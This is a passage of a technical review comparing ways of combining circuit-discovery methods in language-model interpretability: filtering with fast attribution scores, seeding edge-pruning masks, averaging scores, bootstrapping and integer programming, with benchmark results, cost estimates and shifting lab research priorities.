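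A stricter filter leaves less work for the slow search, but that search cannot restore anything the filter has removed. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026) describes a related problem in a transformer that finds formulas to fit data. A greedy search often failed to find small subnetworks because its early deletions ruled out better solutions, and two of the subnetworks it did find were wrong on new inputs. Gu and colleagues describe their threshold only as "very low" and did not tune it, so nobody knows how strict the filter could safely be. They also tested only one task on one model.

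A filter can save more computation when the slow search tests candidates one at a time. In *APP*, Andersen, Rudman and colleagues (2025) ran a filter before path patching, which measures the effect of one attention head on another. They started with FLAP, an existing method for shrinking language models, which scores heads by their weights and activations. FLAP tends to discard heads that respond only to a particular task, so they added a version that multiplies the size of each weight by the difference between the activations on the original and contrasting inputs. A head that behaves the same on both inputs scores about zero.

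On GPT-2 Small, ordinary FLAP removed 45% of all heads and kept 87% of the heads that path patching selects. The contrastive version removed 68% of all heads and kept 86% of those that path patching selects. Because either version alone would lose about one in seven of the selected heads, the combined method searches every head that either version keeps.

Andersen and colleagues tested this on five tasks and four models, the largest with seven billion parameters. The filter removed 56% of the heads on average, and the search took 60 to 93% less time. The saving can exceed 56% because path patching tests pairs of heads, and when 44% of the heads remain, only about 19% of the pairs do (0.44²). The resulting subnetworks overlapped substantially with those from ordinary path patching and performed similarly, though the method ignores MLP blocks.

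### Starting from a fast result

Gu and colleagues used the EAP scores both to remove edges and to set the starting mask values, so their experiment doesn't show which of the two saved time. Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, used scores only as a starting point. Their paper was an entry in a public competition based on the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues. The method, which they call a sequential ensemble, has four steps:

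1. Score every edge with EAP-IG, the more accurate variant of EAP, and rank the edges in each layer by absolute score.
2. Turn the ranks into starting probabilities of keeping each edge, so that the average matches a chosen value, such as 10%.
3. Train the mask for 1,000 steps, a third as many as Bhaskar and colleagues used.
4. Give each edge a positive or negative sign, because a mask value between 0 and 1 does not show whether the edge helps or hinders the right answer.

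For the last step, the program can reuse the sign of the EAP-IG score or calculate a new sign from the gradient of the measurement with respect to the mask value. In tuning, new signs worked better for GPT-2 Small and reused signs worked better for Qwen-2.5.

The two experiments cover different parts of a simple comparison:

| | Ordinary starting values | Starting values from a fast score |
|---|---|---|
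| All edges | Edge Pruning | Mondorf and colleagues |
| Only edges that pass a filter | neither team | Gu and colleagues |

Even the top row is incomplete, because Mondorf and colleagues gave no results for Edge Pruning with ordinary starting values. They expected a good starting point to speed up training but reported no running times.

### Averaging scores

Mondorf and colleagues also averaged the scores from three methods: EAP, EAP-IG with blended inputs and EAP-IG one layer at a time. They call this a parallel ensemble. A plain average worked better than the other ways of merging scores they tried, such as taking the highest or the lowest. Taking the highest score keeps an edge if any method gives it a high score, while taking the lowest keeps it only if every method does. For an edge with scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0, the highest is 0.6, the lowest is 0 and the average is 0.3.

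Their hybrid ensemble averages these three scores with the sequential ensemble's score. The table shows each method's CPR on the competition's hidden test set, and its average CMD. CPR is higher for subnetworks that favour the right answer. CMD measures distance from the full model, so a lower CMD is better.

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 Small | IOI, Qwen-2.5 | Colour questions, Qwen-2.5 | Average CPR | Average CMD |
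|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, blended inputs | 1.89 | 1.73 | 1.15 | 1.59 | 0.03 |
| Sequential ensemble | 2.37 | 1.71 | 1.16 | 1.75 | 0.04 |
| Parallel ensemble | 2.11 | 1.88 | 0.79 | 1.59 | 0.04 |
| Hybrid ensemble | 2.43 | 1.88 | 1.19 | 1.83 | 0.03 |

The hybrid ensemble raised the average CPR by 15%, but about three quarters of that gain came from IOI in GPT-2 Small. The average CMD did not improve. A method can change one measure without changing the other because the benchmark builds different subnetworks for each, ranking edges by signed score for CPR and by absolute score for CMD (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025, *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*). The hybrid ensemble therefore got better at finding edges that favour the right answer, but no better at reproducing the model's behaviour.

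This may be because Mondorf and colleagues chose the mask-training settings that minimised CMD minus CPR on a validation set. CPR typically varied by tenths and CMD by hundredths, so minimising the difference mostly meant maximising CPR.

Plain averaging reduced the CPR for the colour questions from 1.15 to 0.79. Two of the three methods do worse than EAP-IG with blended inputs on this task, but that doesn't necessarily explain the drop. On IOI in Qwen-2.5, EAP alone has a CPR of only 0.26, yet the average that included it did better than any of the three methods. The methods' separate scores are therefore a poor guide to the score of their average. Arad and colleagues, who organised the competition, list only 110 colour questions for training and 50 in the hidden test set, so a change from 1.15 to 1.19 is probably negligible.

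### Resampling and choosing edges

Nikankin and colleagues scored edges only with EAP-IG and changed how the program turns the scores into a subnetwork. They first repeated the scoring on ten bootstrap samples, drawn at random from the training data with repeats allowed. In GPT-2 Small, 9.1% of edges had a positive IOI score in some samples and a negative one in others. For the colour questions in Qwen-2.5, the share was 6.5%.

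The program keeps an edge only if its score is reliably positive or reliably negative. If μ is the edge's mean score and σ the standard deviation across the ten samples, it calculates the range

μ ± 1.96 · σ / √10

Suppose two edges both have a mean score of 0.02. The first has a σ of 0.05, so its range runs from −0.011 to 0.051, and the program drops it because the range includes 0. The second has a σ of 0.02, so its range runs from 0.008 to 0.032, and the program keeps it.

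This test is more lenient than the usual 95% range because it divides the standard deviation across bootstrap samples by √10. The usual range omits that division because the standard deviation already measures the uncertainty of the score. Both edges in the example would fail without the division. Dividing this way means that drawing more samples narrows the range even though the amount of data stays the same. Raising the number of samples from five to fifteen also lowered the CPR for the colour questions in Qwen-2.5 from 1.39 to 1.08.

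A second change reserves a minimum share of the subnetwork for edges with positive scores, because the subnetwork may otherwise contain too many edges that work against the right answer. With room for ten edges and a share of 60%, the program takes the six edges with the highest positive scores, then the four remaining edges with the highest absolute scores.

The third change replaces the greedy construction of the subnetwork with integer linear programming, which finds the set of edges with the highest total score within a size limit. The set must also be properly connected. Suppose there is room for two edges and there are two routes to the output, through A or through B:

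| Route | Score of the edge into the node | Score of the edge to the output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through A | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Through B | 9 | 2 | 11 |

A greedy search that works backwards from the output takes the edge from A first, because 5 is more than 2, and ends with a total of 8. Integer programming compares whole sets and finds the route through B.

In early experiments, integer programming achieved much higher total scores than the greedy search, but the subnetworks were not much more faithful. Nikankin and colleagues suspect that the EAP-IG scores don't estimate the edges' true importance accurately enough. Another likely reason is that the effects of individual edges do not simply add up when edges are redundant or depend on one another. Integer programming also becomes slow when there are many edges, so Nikankin and colleagues consider it poorly suited to larger models.

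The changes did not combine predictably. These are the CMDs on the validation sets, where lower is better:

| Changes | IOI, GPT-2 Small | IOI, Qwen-2.5 | IOI, Gemma-2-2B | Colour questions, Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.041 | 0.025 | 0.056 | 0.123 |
| Bootstrapping | 0.097 | 0.285 | 0.035 | 0.091 |
| Minimum share of positive edges | 0.022 | 0.022 | 0.061 | 0.106 |
| Bootstrapping and minimum share | 0.050 | 0.157 | 0.034 | 0.059 |
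| Integer programming | 0.037 | 0.024 | 0.065 | 0.125 |
| All three | 0.089 | 0.273 | 0.030 | 0.088 |

Bootstrapping made the CMD for IOI in Qwen-2.5 eleven times worse but improved it in Gemma-2-2B. For the colour questions in Gemma-2-2B, bootstrapping and the minimum share worked better together than either did alone. In GPT-2 Small, adding bootstrapping undid the benefit of the minimum share.

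For CMD, Nikankin and colleagues chose integer programming with a minimum share as their best combination. On the public test sets, it beat the ordinary greedy method in four of six cases, but its largest improvement was 0.003 and its largest loss was 0.010. For CPR, they combined integer programming with bootstrapping, which also beat the greedy method in four of six cases.

Results on the hidden test set were also mixed. For the three cases that Mondorf and colleagues also entered, the CPRs were 1.89, 1.71 and 1.04, compared with 1.89, 1.73 and 1.15 for EAP-IG alone. The entry did better than the published EAP-IG scores on some tasks in larger models, such as IOI in Llama-3.1-8B, where its CPR was 2.39 against 2.08. But it did worse on the colour questions in the same model, with a CMD of 0.45 against 0.14 for EAP-IG.

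### How much researchers have tried

Only three teams submitted methods for finding subnetworks to the 2025 competition, eight methods in total, and a fourth team submitted two methods for locating concepts. Two of the first three teams combined or modified existing methods in the ways described here, while the third, Brunello and colleagues, scored whole paths. Two of the organisers, Arad and Belinkov, were also on the team with Nikankin.

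Arad and colleagues concluded that ensembles were promising but that no method was clearly best, because the ranking depended on the measure. They did not compare running times. Many combinations of method, model and task have no result, for reasons that could range from limited memory to a shortage of GPUs before the deadline.

More combinations have appeared since then. Andersen and colleagues published theirs in November 2025. Guided-AP, published by Zhang and colleagues in October 2026, uses a few exact patching results to correct fast estimates. Anani and colleagues built their certificates on an existing search. Each study tests its own combination, and none compares filters, starting values, averages and resampling under the same conditions.

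### Obstacles to a broader comparison

Scores from different methods can be hard to combine because they are on different scales. EAP scores, unlike mask values, can be negative. Suppose two edges have EAP scores of 0.02 and −0.01 and mask values of 0.4 and 0.5. The averages are 0.21 and 0.245, so the second edge ranks higher even though its negative EAP score marks it as harmful. Replacing scores with ranks would put them on the same scale, but would discard the size of the gaps between them.

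Information flow routes are also difficult to average with other methods because the scores of the edges into each node add up to 1. Mondorf and colleagues had to rescale the other methods' scores in the same way. The results were clearly worse than those of EAP-IG, so they left the method out of their final entries.

Methods also differ in what they score. A head in layer 5 of GPT-2 Small, counting from 0, has 198 incoming edges and 224 outgoing ones. If one method selects this head and another selects 20 of its 422 edges, the two results may or may not imply the same role for the head. Combining edges with autoencoder features or parts of a weight matrix is harder still. The filters and ensembles tested so far avoid this problem by combining methods that score the same units.

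Tuning adds to the computation. Mondorf and colleagues considered two or three values for each of ten settings in their sequential ensemble, giving 17,496 combinations. Trying them all for one model and task would take about six months on one GPU, at 15 minutes per run. They used an optimiser that tries only some of the combinations, but had to repeat the search for each model and task. Nikankin and colleagues found that the best minimum share of positive edges also varied between models and tasks.

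Comparing a combination with simpler methods is unfair because the combination has more settings to adjust, and so more chances to do well on the validation set. Scores for the same baseline can also vary. For IOI in GPT-2 Small, Nikankin and colleagues report a CPR of 2.49 for greedy selection with EAP-IG scores on the public test set, while Mondorf and colleagues use a published value of 1.85. That gap is larger than most of the gains from combining methods. Mondorf and colleagues say they could not exactly reproduce the published baselines.

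The goal of combining methods is also unclear, because nobody knows the right subnetwork in an ordinary trained model. Andersen and colleagues treat the path patching result as correct and test only whether their shortcut preserves it. On a task about Python documentation, one of their pruned subnetworks performed better than the path patching subnetwork, even though it lacked some of the heads that path patching had found. They conclude that the path patching result may be neither unique nor minimal. The correct answer is known for the benchmark's planted subnetwork, but none of the competition entries has a score on it.

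Finally, combining methods cannot correct an error that they all share. Suppose three methods have random errors of the same typical size. Averaging their results reduces the typical error by 42% if the errors are independent, but by only 3% if every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.9.

EAP, EAP-IG and Edge Pruning all use contrasting inputs, so they can all miss parts that behave the same way on both inputs. They also all rely on gradients. Zhang and Wang cite evidence that gradient-based methods are systematically biased by the way attention redistributes its weights, which must add up to 1. Exact patching avoids that bias, but according to *IBCircuit* (2026), it treats parts as independent and often inserts activations that the model would be unlikely to produce.

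A useful second method would therefore differ from the first in its weaknesses as well as its speed. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* describes one candidate, ACC++, which traces information through attention in a single forward pass without patching.

### What a controlled study would vary

Ten methods give 10 × 9 = 90 ordered pairs in which one method's result feeds into another, and 2¹⁰ − 10 − 1 = 1,013 groups of two or more whose scores could be averaged. Testing all 1,103 combinations on the 11 model-task pairs in the competition's results would take 12,133 experiments before any tuning.

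Most of these experiments would not require a new search. Once all ten methods have scored the edges for each of the 11 pairings, which takes 110 searches, a program can calculate every average from the saved scores, though it would still have to test the resulting subnetworks. Researchers can also rule out many of the ordered pairs, since there is little point in using a slow method as a filter for a fast one.

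A good first study would make the missing comparison between filters and starting values. It could try four filters, which keep 100%, 50%, 25% or 10% of the edges, each with ordinary starting values and with values from EAP. Five random starting points for each combination would make 40 runs. At 49 minutes per run, this would take about 33 hours on one GPU for IOI in GPT-2 Small, or less if the filters save time. The results would show whether the saving that Gu and colleagues found came from the filter or the starting values, and how strict a filter can be before it removes important heads.

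Controls would be just as important. A random filter of the same size would show whether the EAP scores matter, and ordinary Edge Pruning stopped after 1,579 seconds would show whether the combination does better than training for less time. Each method should get the same amount of tuning. The reported time should include the computation for every step, as in the study by Zhang and colleagues, which counts collecting exact measurements, fitting a correction and checking the result.

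The study should then repeat the comparison on other tasks and models, with new samples of examples and more than one kind of ablation. Planted subnetworks would be especially useful if they contained redundant routes and heads that work only together, because a filter is most likely to fail on these. Researchers should also run each final subnetwork as a whole, since accurate scores for its parts are not enough to show that it works.

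### Changed priorities and AI agents

Two leading laboratories have moved away from trying to explain whole networks in terms of their parts. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the company's team had shifted over the previous year from complete reverse-engineering to problems that bear more directly on AI safety. Neel Nanda, who proposed attribution patching, and Arthur Conmy, who led the work on ACDC, were among those who wrote it.

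One research team was disappointed with progress in reverse-engineering neural networks, including its own. Most existing techniques struggle with the behaviours that now matter most, which involve large models, long chains of reasoning and tool use. Networks also compensate when researchers ablate a part, which makes ablation results hard to interpret. The team still considers reverse-engineering a reasonable bet, but wants to judge it by whether it helps with practical tasks. It recommends trying the simplest method first and adding complexity only when that fails. By this standard, combining search methods would be justified only if it solved a problem that a single method could not.

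On 3 December 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar shift in Anthropic's interpretability team. The team had long aimed to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable parts. It now concentrates on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on new ways of describing how models think at different levels of detail. One reason is that models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so researchers need to monitor their internal processing. Another is that researchers need to investigate cases where AI systems have behaved badly.

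These changes may leave fewer people to work on combining search methods, but they don't explain why so few had done so before. The competition took place before Google DeepMind's announcement, and the teams behind the filters and ensembles described here came from neither laboratory. Most of their members worked at universities, and Gu and colleagues worked at Algoverse, a small research organisation.

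AI agents could make systematic comparisons much less laborious. Google DeepMind reports that researchers have standardised some interpretability investigations enough for agents to carry them out. In an essay, Cammarata recommends running experiments "at agentic scale" to test explanations of neurons and circuits. An agent could convert scores between formats, run the 40-run comparison overnight on several GPUs and repeat it for other tasks. None of the studies of combined methods measures how much this would save. Each search would still need the same computation unless the agents found a faster way to run it.

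When experiments take little compute, it is also easier to mistake luck for progress. If 1,013 combinations were equally good and their test scores differed only by independent random errors, the best score would on average be about three standard deviations above the mean. Real combinations share methods, so their errors are correlated and the effect would be smaller. But an agent that picked the best of 1,013 combinations using 50 colour questions would still have to test it on new questions to find out whether it was really better.
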